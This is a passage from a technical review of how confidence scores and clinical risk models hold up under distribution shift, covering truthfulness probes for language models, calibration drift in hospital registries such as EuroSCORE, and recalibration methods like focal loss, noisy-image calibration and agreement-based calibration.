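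Using fewer dimensions does not always help. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on TriviaQA and kept only the directions in which the training activations varied most. With 32 directions, a probe for Gemma-2-2b kept 82% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, but only 26% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. On PopQA, it needed 256 directions to match a probe that used the full activation. The directions that vary most in one dataset may not be the ones that matter in another. The six directions that helped with Qwen3-Coder were found by a different kind of search, and random directions did not help.

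### Labels and larger probes

A probe can learn shortcuts because of how its training examples are labelled. If right answers in the training set tend to be shorter than wrong ones, the probe may learn to score short answers highly. Bhandari and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Right and wrong answers can each come with either word, which gives four kinds of example. With equal numbers of each kind, answer length alone does not predict the label.

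They trained these probes on TriviaQA for three small models and compared them with probes trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels. On two new datasets, PopQA and HaluEval, the probes trained on four-class labels had the higher AUROC in five of six comparisons. For Gemma-2-2b, AUROC was 0.745 against 0.654 on HaluEval and 0.653 against 0.541 on PopQA. On TriviaQA, the probes trained on ordinary labels did better for two of the three models, as one would expect if those labels had let the probes learn shortcuts specific to that dataset.

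The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the four-class probes also read the activation at a different position, the added word instead of the end of the answer. The method also does not entirely rule out shortcuts. If short answers are usually right, then the added word is usually accurate when it is "True" after a short answer or "False" after a long one. A non-linear probe can learn this combination, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have done something similar.

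Bhandari and colleagues' best probes were small neural networks, which beat linear probes in five of the six tests on new data. Srey and colleagues, however, found that networks more complex than a linear probe generally transferred worse. The amount of data may explain the difference. Srey and colleagues had at most about 1,000 labelled answers per dataset, while Bhandari and colleagues trained on more than 600,000 examples for each model. With few examples, a flexible probe can more easily learn chance patterns in the training set. Even with plenty of data, the neural network wasn't always better. For Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, it scored 0.573, while a probe based only on the difference between average activations scored 0.672.

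Ordinary labels also have to be accurate. Srey and colleagues compared automatic markers with a human on 100 answers from SciQ, a set of science questions. A measure of word overlap with the reference answer agreed with the human 55% of the time, and a language model acting as judge did so 94% of the time. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had higher AUROCs. Bhandari and colleagues used approximate text matching, which counts a request for clarification as a wrong answer. Their models asked for clarification far more often on PopQA than on TriviaQA, so some of the apparent loss on PopQA may come from a change in what the label "wrong" covers.

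### Conflicting results or different distances

The successes and failures are mostly compatible, because the studies changed different things. Asking the same questions in French or Spanish leaves the task unchanged, and so does switching between two sets of short-answer questions. Switching from algorithm puzzles to library tasks changes the subject, the model's accuracy and how reliable its "Yes" answers are. Probe performance generally dropped less in the first two cases than in the third. But no single measure of distance fits all the results, since moving from French to Japanese reduced performance slightly on one set of questions and greatly on another.

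The disagreement about a general truth signal is harder to settle. Transfer from French to Spanish, or from TriviaQA to HaluEval, shows that some of what a probe learns is shared between datasets. But a signal of question difficulty would also transfer, as would one that only repeats information in the output probabilities. Among these studies, only the code experiments separated difficulty from correctness under shift, and their probes were weak at telling right from wrong solutions to the same problem. The results fit several partly shared signals better than a single one that works everywhere.

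How a probe compares with methods that need no labels matters more to someone deciding whether to use one. Srey and colleagues made this comparison on longer texts, splitting a model's descriptions of people, books, cities and other subjects into single factual claims. A probe on Qwen-3-8B's last-layer activation, trained on 256 claims from biographies, had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set, compared with 0.67 for the entropy of the model's output. On eight other sets of texts, including a second set of biographies, the probe did worse than entropy, averaging 0.62 against 0.68.

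Labels from the target can restore the probe's advantage over entropy, and a small number may be enough. On the original biographies, a probe trained on 64 claims scored 0.65, slightly below entropy, and one trained on 128 claims scored 0.72.

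## Records of clinical risk models at new times and hospitals

A clinical risk model takes a patient's recorded characteristics, such as age and heart function, and returns the probability of an event, such as death before leaving hospital. Medical registries record both these characteristics and whether the event happened, so researchers can check one fixed formula year after year, or in one hospital after another, without collecting new labels. For some models, these records span a decade or more, during which patients and treatments changed in ways that no experimenter arranged.

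Most of the scores in earlier sections estimate whether a classifier's answer is right, as in the tests Bernhardt and colleagues ran on medical images. A risk model's score is itself the prediction, so the event takes the place of the correctness label. If a patient with a predicted risk of 10% dies, the model wasn't necessarily wrong, since one in ten such patients should die. AUROC here compares the scores of patients who had the event with those of patients who didn't. Evidence about risk models still bears on confidence estimators because both produce probabilities that developers fit on one population and others use on another.

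### Errors of level and errors of spread

Clinical researchers usually describe calibration with two numbers instead of ECE. Both come from fitting a line to the patients' outcomes, using log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. Predictions are too extreme when the slope is below 1 and too close to the middle when it is above 1. With b = 0.5 and a = 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the event 75% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have it 25% of the time.

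Calibration-in-the-large is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It measures whether predictions are too high or too low overall, and its ideal value is 0. At −0.7, the true odds are about half the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 20% should be 11%. Many studies also report the ratio of observed to expected events, which is below 1 when a model predicts too many events.

Recalculating every risk with a new a and b is the same as Platt scaling, and it doesn't change AUROC as long as b is positive.

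### Drift over the years

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, use the term calibration drift for a mismatch between predicted and observed event rates that grows over time. Drift can begin before a model is released. They point out that if an event becomes steadily more common during five years of data collection, a model fitted to all five years is calibrated to the middle of the period, not its end.

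The best-known case is EuroSCORE, a 1999 model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, so the model went from predicting about 1.4 times as many deaths as occurred to predicting 2.7 times as many. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

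The average prediction rose because patients became older and, according to their records, sicker. If the link between recorded risk and death had stayed as it was in 2001, mortality would have risen to about 5.6%, but it was half that. Surgery and anaesthesia had improved, which may have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients.

The type of model seems to matter little. Van Calster and colleagues also describe models for kidney injury in hospital, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. Researchers fitted them to 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals and followed them until 2012. AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

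Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, examined what drifts over time, using 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive-care units in southern Poland between 2010 and early 2020. They split the admissions by date into five equal groups. They fitted a model using 37 patient characteristics to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on.

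The model's ranking of patients did not get worse over the four tests, with AUROCs of 0.759, 0.752, 0.781 and 0.795, and the calibration slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.19. But in the last period the model predicted 44.4% mortality, almost the same as the 44.2% average of the four earlier periods, while actual mortality was 40.5%.

This error is small compared with EuroSCORE's, but it is less certain than the size of the registry suggests. The number of units sending in data fell from 29 in the first period to 15 in the last, so the change over time partly reflects a change of hospitals. Liberski and colleagues also could not confirm the outcome code in 756 of the 5,069 records from the last period. They count these patients as survivors, which is reasonable because the other fields in those records suggest survival. Without those records, mortality in the last period would be 47.6%, higher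 than the model predicted for the whole group. The model was built for the study, so no doctor had used it.

### What resetting the baseline repairs

Liberski and colleagues distinguish level drift, in which the overall risk changes but each characteristic keeps its relative weight, from structural drift, in which the relative weights change.

Resetting the baseline means choosing a new value of a from recent outcomes. Like the odds correction for a changed error rate, this multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it corrects level drift, where everyone's odds are wrong by the same factor. It can't correct structural drift, where some patients need their risk raised and others need it lowered. If all the weights have become too strong by the same proportion, a new slope will correct them. Otherwise someone has to estimate the weights again.

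They conclude that their model suffered from level drift. The steady slope supports this but can't rule out structural drift. For example, a model might give a 20% risk of death to cancer patients and to an equal number of patients with heart failure. If the true risk falls to 10% in the first group and rises to 30% in the second, 20% of these patients still die overall, so calibration looks perfect even though the predicted risk is wrong for both groups.

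Something similar may have happened in the Polish data. Cancer had almost no association with death in the first period (an odds ratio of 0.96) but was associated with much lower odds of death in the second (0.46), while the odds ratio for cardiac arrest rose from 2.58 to 4.00. After adjustment for the other characteristics, 15 of the 37 associations still differed significantly between periods. Liberski and colleagues attribute the model's stability to changes that partly cancel out. A hospital that only needs an accurate average can therefore reset the baseline, but a doctor who relies on the prediction for a cancer patient needs the model to be calibrated among cancer patients, as in multicalibration.

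### Moving to another hospital

*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small study, appears at first to show that a model can still rank patients well by risk at a new hospital while its calibration gets much worse. The team trained a random forest to predict which patients with thyroid cancer would stop responding to radioactive iodine, a standard treatment. They used data from 212 patients at a hospital in Nanjing, 32 of whom stopped responding. They tested the model on other patients from the same hospital and on patients from a second hospital in the region.

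| | Same hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (cases) | 90 (14) | 122 (18) |
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |
| Average predicted risk | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Observed rate | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| High-risk group, predicted | 41% | 68% |
| High-risk group, observed | 75% | 37% |

The calibration slope was very poor at the second hospital (0.304), but it was already 0.366 at the first, so most of the problem with the spread of the predictions came from the model rather than the move. The likely reason is overfitting, since the forest had only 32 cases to learn from and its AUROC on its own training data was 0.978.

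The model underpredicted cases at the first hospital, with about half the true number, and overpredicted them at the second, with 1.6 times the true number. The odds correction could not have fixed this, because the condition was about equally common in both places. The patients' characteristics differed, however. The model's second most influential input, a mutation, was present in 7.5% of the training patients and 23.8% of those at the second hospital. Being 55 or older, the most influential input, was also more common there.

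A threshold chosen on the training data therefore produced different error rates at the two hospitals, even though the AUROCs were equal. At the first hospital, the model flagged 2.6% of the patients who did not develop the condition, and 82% of its warnings were right. At the second, it flagged 20% of such patients, and only 40% of its warnings were right.

The second hospital had only 18 cases, so all of these figures for it are rough. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that such a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases. Follow-up was also shorter at the second hospital, with a median of 16 months against 33 months or more at the first. Some patients may have developed the condition later, in which case the model's overprediction was smaller than it looks.

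*Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a large test of EuroSCORE II, a model in use that replaced the original EuroSCORE in 2012. The developers of EuroSCORE II had used data on 22,381 patients from 154 hospitals in 43 countries. Van Dijk and colleagues applied the model to all 103,404 heart and chest operations in the Dutch national registry from 2013 to 2019, grouped into three-month periods.

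AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.89, and the calibration slope was between 0.85 and 1.21, centred around 1. Calibration-in-the-large was between −0.81 and −0.02, so the true odds of death were between 44% and 98% of the predicted odds. Some of this variation is due to chance, since a three-month period had only about 103 deaths. About a third of the patients were missing at least one value, which the researchers filled in statistically.

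Unlike its predecessor's, EuroSCORE II's error did not grow over time. The model predicted too many deaths throughout, even though the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%. Van Dijk and colleagues also mention an earlier study at a single Dutch centre, where the model predicted too few deaths. If both results are right, resetting the baseline to the national average would have worsened the predictions at that centre.

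The spread between places can be much wider. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of a model for death from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average slope was 0.50. From the variation among the groups, the researchers calculated ranges that should contain 95% of new groups. The range for observed deaths divided by expected deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so at a new hospital the model could predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many. The range for AUROC was 0.63 to 0.87.

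Some models keep their calibration. *Prognostic score for predicting respiratory admissions* describes a score for patients with chronic lung disease. In an outside group of patients, its calibration-in-the-large was −0.15, its calibration slope was 0.92 and its AUROC was 0.73. It slightly overestimated risk only for patients with very high predicted risks.

### When ranking fails too

Ranking is usually steadier than calibration in these records, but it can still vary widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combines 22 studies of models that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells to hospitals. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In independent tests on more than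 900,000 patients, the AUROC averaged 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one network, it ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

The performance of other Epic models fell less in independent tests. The ranking score of the model that warns of a patient's deterioration averaged 0.79 in those tests, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own. Most of the studies did not report calibration, so they can't show whether calibration failed more often than ranking did.

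A model's AUROC can fall at a new hospital even if what the model learned still holds there. If the patients resemble one another more, their risks are closer together and harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 heart disease models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on new data. After adjustment for differences between the patients, it was 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more similar.

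A model may also have learned patterns in how a particular hospital works. In another of their examples, a neural network detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, weight and similar traits, and to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and the priority of the doctor's request. Most of the network's apparent skill came from clues that might not be present at another hospital.

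### Predictions that change the outcome

Using a clinical model can cause drift, because its predictions can change patients' outcomes. For example, a prediction that a patient will die may lead a doctor to prevent the death. Fixed benchmarks don't have this cause of drift, since labelling a photograph doesn't change what is in it.

An accurate and useful model can look worthless in later records if doctors act on its predictions. For example, a model might correctly predict a 30% risk of death for 1,000 patients and a 10% risk for another 1,000. If doctors then give the first group a treatment that prevents two-thirds of the deaths, mortality will be 10% in both groups. In the records, the model will appear to have predicted three times too many deaths in the first group, and its AUROC will have fallen to 0.5. If an analyst refits the model to these records, it will give everyone a risk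 of 10%, and doctors who follow it may stop treating the patients who need it.

The opposite can happen when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model puts the patient's chance of survival at 9%. The hospital reserves its blood-oxygenating machines for patients with a chance of at least 10%, so this patient doesn't get one and dies. The death seems to confirm the prediction. If developers retrain the model on such cases, its estimates for similar patients fall further. Monitoring would not raise an alarm, because the predictions match the outcomes.

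Doctors who use a model may also change which patients enter the records. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) is a plan to study about 14,000 visits guided by T-MACS, a model that hospitals in Greater Manchester use for patients with chest pain. T-MACS puts patients with less than a 2% chance of a heart attack or a related condition in a group that can safely go home. The researchers expect its use to alter both the mix of patients and the links between symptoms and outcomes. Treatment has this effect without a model too, since doctors also treat people according to their own sense of the risk, as *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* points out.

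### Tracing a change to its cause

Registries show the size and direction of a risk model's error in the patients hospitals actually treated, but they are much weaker evidence about its cause. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 15 years of national data, reports that the in-hospital death rate among patients in their eighties halved to 4.4%, while their average EuroSCORE stayed high. It credits better care around the operation, but adds that the later patients were probably fitter for their age. EuroSCORE does not measure that kind of fitness, so either explanation could account for these figures. Surgeons' use of the score to select or prepare patients could also have contributed.

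Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, met the same difficulty with a model that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee uses daily to predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. From 2018, the ratio of observed to expected returns varied without a trend, but it seemed to fall in the last year of monitoring. Davis and colleagues note that the model may have been becoming miscalibrated, or the hospital may have been getting better at keeping patients well. If the hospital was improving, resetting the baseline would hide the improvement from anyone using the model to judge the quality of care.

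Another Vanderbilt model flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. During its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have either. The number jumped in February 2021, when the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the median afterwards was 136. Among the kinds of patients the model had covered before, the number was still only 22, so its performance on them had hardly changed. Davis and colleagues could explain the jump because they knew when the hospital had broadened the group and could still measure the original group separately.

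## Trials of methods for keeping confidence reliable under shift

Hospitals can correct a risk model's baseline because they eventually learn each patient's outcome. Many users of confidence scores never get labels for their target data, or get them too late, so researchers have looked for methods that need few or no labels. Some, such as ensembles and the meta-learning of Qu and colleagues, need no target data. Others need unlabelled target inputs, as importance weighting does, or a few target labels.

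### Focal loss

A developer who knows nothing about a coming shift can still try to stop the task model from becoming overconfident in the first place. The usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right class, and minimising it keeps enlarging the logits. Mukhoti and colleagues replaced it with focal loss, which other researchers had introduced in 2017 for object detection:

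focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

With γ = 0, this is the ordinary loss. With a larger γ, examples that the model already classifies confidently count for less. Compared with ordinary training, focal loss multiplies the gradient for the network's last layer by

(1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ − 1) × log p

For γ = 3, this factor is about 1.13 at p = 0.2, 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. Examples with p of 0.9 or higher hardly change the weights, so training does little to enlarge the logits further. Mukhoti and colleagues used γ = 5 for examples with p below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest.

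Focal loss worked well on ordinary test images. For one network, it cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 17.5% to 4.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.4% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling removed much of this advantage, lowering ECE to 3.4% and 1.4% for the network trained without focal loss and to 2.0% and 1.0% for the one trained with it. On a set of film reviews, focal loss raised ECE from 7.4% to 9.2%. The best temperature there was 0.7, which means the confidence scores had become too low.

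In their tests on unfamiliar images, Mukhoti and colleagues measured detection rather than calibration. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers rose from 0.617 to 0.908 for one network and from 0.968 to 0.983 for another.

Roschewitz and colleagues also compared focal loss with other training methods on realistic shifts, and none consistently beat ordinary training after recalibration. Even without recalibration, focal loss had the lowest error on at most one of the eight datasets. As a remedy for shift, it is now mainly of historical interest, although it can still help a developer who cannot recalibrate.

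### Recalibrating on noisy images

Recalibration on clean data often leaves calibration error on shifted data unchanged. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of large models pretrained on satellite images, for example, one model's ECE under heavy cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped only partly. A Gaussian-process classifier on top of the model roughly halved the overconfidence.

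Tomani and colleagues therefore changed the data used for recalibration. They added random noise to labelled validation images at ten strengths, chosen so that the classifier's accuracy fell in equal steps from its normal level to that of random guessing. They then fitted standard calibrators to all the noisy copies together, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct high and low scores by different amounts.

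They tested the calibrators on rotated, shifted, sheared and zoomed CIFAR-10 images and on the standard ImageNet corruptions. The table shows average ECE for some of their networks.

| Network and data | No recalibration | Temperature, clean images | Temperature, noisy images | Isotonic, clean images | Isotonic, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
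| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| Xception, ImageNet | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.101 |

Fitting the calibrator on noisy images reduced the error in 51 of the 55 combinations of network and calibrator. Three of the four exceptions involved temperature scaling or a close variant of it, and for VGG19 on ImageNet the error doubled. Isotonic regression improved more, partly because it did badly when fitted on clean images. The method also reduced the error on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of familiar objects from odd angles and on unusual backgrounds.

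The trade-off with temperature scaling was poor calibration on ordinary images, where error rose to about that of an unrecalibrated network. Isotonic regression largely avoided this problem.

The main reason for doubt is that the test images were about as severely distorted as the images used to fit the calibrator. Both sets ranged in ten steps from undistorted to so badly distorted that the classifier was often close to guessing. Under a milder shift, far fewer images would be that hard to classify, and a calibrator fitted to so many of them might make the confidence scores too low.

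Qu and colleagues object more broadly that both methods may overfit certain examples instead of preparing for shifts in general, because focal loss emphasises rare examples and perturbation adds an extra set of them. Temperature scaling can't memorise images, because it fits only one number. But that number can suit the added noise and not the real shift, which may have happened with VGG19. The results on ObjectNet and on unseen distortions show that the benefit is not limited to noise.

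### Choosing a calibration set by average confidence

If the right correction depends on how severe the shift is, unlabelled target images might help to choose it. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) made six labelled calibration sets from the same source images, one with the originals and five with increasingly pixelated versions, and fitted a temperature to each. For a new target, their adaptive method computes the classifier's average confidence on the unlabelled images and uses the temperature of the calibration set with the closest average. A sample of 100 target images was enough. A simpler version pools all six sets and fits one temperature, much like the method of Tomani and colleagues, and requires no target data.

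Both versions outperform the competing methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images with other kinds of distortion. The table shows ECE on less artificial shifts. ImageNet-V2 is the newer set of photographs collected to imitate ImageNet. Office-Home has 12 shifts between art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, and VisDA-2017 shifts from computer-generated images to real ones. CPCS and TransCal are importance-weighting methods.

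| Method | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet sketches | Office-Home, average | VisDA-2017, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 8.8% | 22.3% | 14.0% | 22.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.8% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |
| CPCS | 5.3% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| TransCal | 12.3% | 52.2% | 11.3% | 27.2% |
| Pooled sets | 4.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Adaptive choice of set | 4.4% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 17.2% |

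The adaptive method cut the error on sketches by a third compared with temperature scaling, but on Office-Home it was slightly worse than doing nothing. Pooling the pixelated sets worked well on distortions but hardly helped with sketches.

On four of the 12 Office-Home shifts, the adaptive method had the same error as plain temperature scaling, which suggests that it chose the undistorted set. One of these was the shift from art to clip art, where the error was 28%. Average confidence on the clip art must have looked normal even though accuracy had fallen well below it, as on target B in the worked example.

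The way these classifiers were trained probably made the problem worse. For Office-Home, Salvador and colleagues trained the network with unlabelled target images until its features for source and target were hard to tell apart. This can improve accuracy, but it also tends to make confidence on the target resemble confidence on the source, which removes the signal that the adaptive method relies on.

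### Adapting to a retrained task model

A confidence estimator can also become unreliable when the questions stay the same but the task model changes. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, studied language models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to use a search engine. They trained several estimators on the original model's reasoning and applied them to the retrained model. On Natural Questions, one estimator's AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.491 and another's from 0.773 to 0.559. Two methods that depend less on the details of the reasoning remained more reliable, with AUROCs of 0.656 and 0.689 after retraining.

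To find the cause, Ren and colleagues looked at questions where both models had received the same search results and given the same final answer, so the correctness labels were identical. The estimators still did worse on the retrained model. Replacing its reasoning with the original model's recovered 11% to 52% of the remaining loss, depending on the estimator. The estimators were fitted to a style of reasoning that reinforcement learning had changed.

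Their remedy relies on how stable the model's answers are. They stop the model just before its final answer, sample five short answers, and measure how many match the original answer, how concentrated they are, and how far the most common answer leads the next. Stable answers were more often correct both before and after retraining.

The estimator first learns from labelled answers by the original model, using the model's activations, statistics about its searches and the stability measures. To adapt it, Ren and colleagues rank unlabelled answers from the retrained model by stability and by agreement with the original model's answers. They then fit a small correction to the scores, which minimises

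disagreement with the stability ranking + 0.1 × average of (new score − old score)²

The second term keeps the correction small because stability is only indirect evidence of correctness. A version of Platt scaling fitted on the original model's labelled answers turns the corrected scores into probabilities.

The table gives averages over four question sets. DACA calibrates a retrained model by comparing its answers with the original model's. The random forest takes the model's internal predictions at different layers as input.

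| Estimator, used on the retrained model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | 0.65 | 0.151 |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.069 |
| Ren and colleagues, without adaptation | 0.704 | 0.065 |
| Ren and colleagues, with adaptation | 0.721 | 0.069 |

Adaptation accounts for only 0.017 of the method's lead in AUROC and slightly worsens calibration. Most of the improvement came before the method used any target data, probably because of the three stability measures. Their plain average had an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 by itself, though Ren and colleagues report that stability alone is not sufficient.

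Adaptation can also hurt when there are few target questions. Average AUROC fell to 0.631 with two questions and to 0.668 with four. It took eight questions to beat no adaptation, and 64 to reach 0.716.

In a harder test, they trained the estimator on TriviaQA and applied it to the retrained model's answers on other question sets. Its AUROC was 0.748 on Natural Questions and 0.621 on a set that requires combining several facts, higher than any rival method's. Its calibration was less reliable, with an ECE of 0.204 on one small set of hard questions.

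### Training on many models' answers

A developer can train an estimator on more varied data from the start instead of adapting it to each target. The question-answering calibrators trained on a third dataset were a small-scale example. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-8B, on eight correctness datasets. Each contained one task model's answers to MMLU questions, labelled right or wrong. The task models ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The estimator takes the question, the answer and the task model's name as input, and its probability of replying "yes" is the confidence score.

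Xiao and colleagues found little sign that models have private knowledge of their own mistakes. If they did, this would be a poor plan. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge their own answers and each other's. Qwen, which knew more of the right answers, was better at judging both models' answers. When the models saw only the questions, they did about equally well.

The table compares the general estimator with estimators trained on the target. The target is a new task model answering MMLU questions in the first two rows and a new dataset in the others.

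| Target | AUROC, trained on target | AUROC, general | ECE, trained on target | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.023 | 0.105 |
| TriviaQA, after recalibration | – | 0.896 | – | 0.031 |

On new task models, the general estimator matched or beat estimators trained for them. On TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as an estimator trained on that dataset, but its calibration error was more than four times as large. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 labelled answers, removed most of that gap.

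The estimator seems to judge answers largely from what it has learned about the subject, which would explain why its ranking transfers. In a version given only the chosen option, removing the task model's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. If the estimator does rely on what it has learned, it has less information for judging answers to questions it cannot answer itself. MMLU and TriviaQA both draw heavily on factual knowledge, so transfer between them is not a severe test.

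The comparison on new task models gives the general estimator a slight advantage, because Xiao and colleagues trained it on as many examples as eight specific estimators combined, or about eight times as many as any one of them. A developer with correctness records for many models would have the same advantage, but the result doesn't show that variety alone produced the gain.

### Agreement in place of correctness

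Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, calibrate confidence without correctness labels. They have the model answer each unlabelled question twice and record whether the two final answers agree. One such comparison gives little information about a single question, but when a calibrator groups many questions with similar scores, the share of pairs that agree estimates how consistently the model repeats its answers to such questions.

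The method first trains a logistic regression to predict agreement from the model's internal activation at the end of its first answer. It then uses isotonic regression on separate questions to adjust the predictions to match the observed rate of agreement. After deployment, the model answers each question only once. A variant skips the logistic regression and recalibrates the average probability of the words in the answer.

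Zollo and colleagues prove that the scores become calibrated to agreement as the number of questions n grows, whatever the distribution of the data, as long as calibration and test questions come from the same one. The bound on the error shrinks slowly, roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. For correctness, the error at a score c is at most

|agreement at c − c| + |accuracy at c − agreement at c|

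Using more unlabelled questions reduces only the first part. If a model always repeats the same mistake, its answers agree 100% of the time but its accuracy is zero, and the method cannot detect this.

The trials under shift tested how well the calibrator transferred between groups of languages in a multilingual mathematics set, between two mathematics sets, and between three question-answering sets. The table shows average ECE. In the last row, confidence is the share of 100 sampled answers that agree with the model's answer, which takes far more compute.

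| Score | New languages | New mathematics set | New question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities recalibrated on agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Two-stage method | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The two-stage method nearly halved the error on new languages and new question sets but barely reduced it on new mathematics sets. Recalibrating the token probabilities made them worse on the mathematics sets, so the relationship between those probabilities and agreement had changed there.

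Token probabilities are also a weak baseline because they had not been recalibrated. The more informative baseline would be the same two-stage procedure fitted on source questions with correctness labels. Zollo and colleagues tested this without a shift and got an ECE of 0.051, compared with 0.083 for agreement, but they did not include it in their main results under shift.

The method needs only questions, so a developer who can collect some from the target can refit the calibrator on them. In trials on the same datasets without a shift, ECE was 0.046 for mathematics and 0.119 for question answering, lower than the 0.095 and 0.157 in the table. Refitting removes the shift between calibration and use, but agreement may still be a poor guide to correctness on the target.

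### How a trial can flatter a method

A researcher who tests on a labelled target can use its labels, even unintentionally, to choose settings that a developer without labels could not choose. On Office-Home, the best single method, TransCal, had an average ECE of 11.3%. Choosing the best of the six methods for each of the 12 shifts would lower this to 9.6% without improving any method. Picking a noise level, a layer or a stopping point by its results on the target has the same effect but is less visible.

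Fixing such choices in advance avoids the problem. Roschewitz and colleagues set the strength of label smoothing and entropy regularisation from results on source data, because a developer would not have the shifted data. Zollo and colleagues used the same settings for all models and datasets. They later found that a higher sampling temperature seemed to help slightly, but kept their original results as the main ones.

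A method can also look general because the test shifts resemble those used to develop it. Salvador and colleagues excluded pixelation from their tests on distorted images, but the other distortions came from the same benchmark and had the same five strengths. Results on sketches and Office-Home were much less uniform. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a similar gap for AugMix, which distorts images heavily during training. Networks trained with it were well calibrated on artificial corruptions but poorly calibrated on the real shifts in WILDS, which includes tissue slides from new hospitals and wildlife pictures from new places. The paper's own training method had the lowest ECE on the slides, at 2.4%, but was only competitive on the wildlife and satellite pictures.

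Reporting only calibration can hide that a confidence score is of little use for selecting answers. In Zollo and colleagues' trials without a shift, token probabilities recalibrated on agreement had an average ECE of 0.069, lower than the 0.090 for agreement among 100 samples. But their AUROC was 0.647, against 0.836 for agreement among the samples. A system that answers only when confidence is high would do far better with the 100 samples. They also had the better Brier score, at 0.125 against 0.167. For the shifted datasets, the main results give ECE and the Brier score but no AUROC, so they don't show how much of its ranking ability the two-stage method kept.
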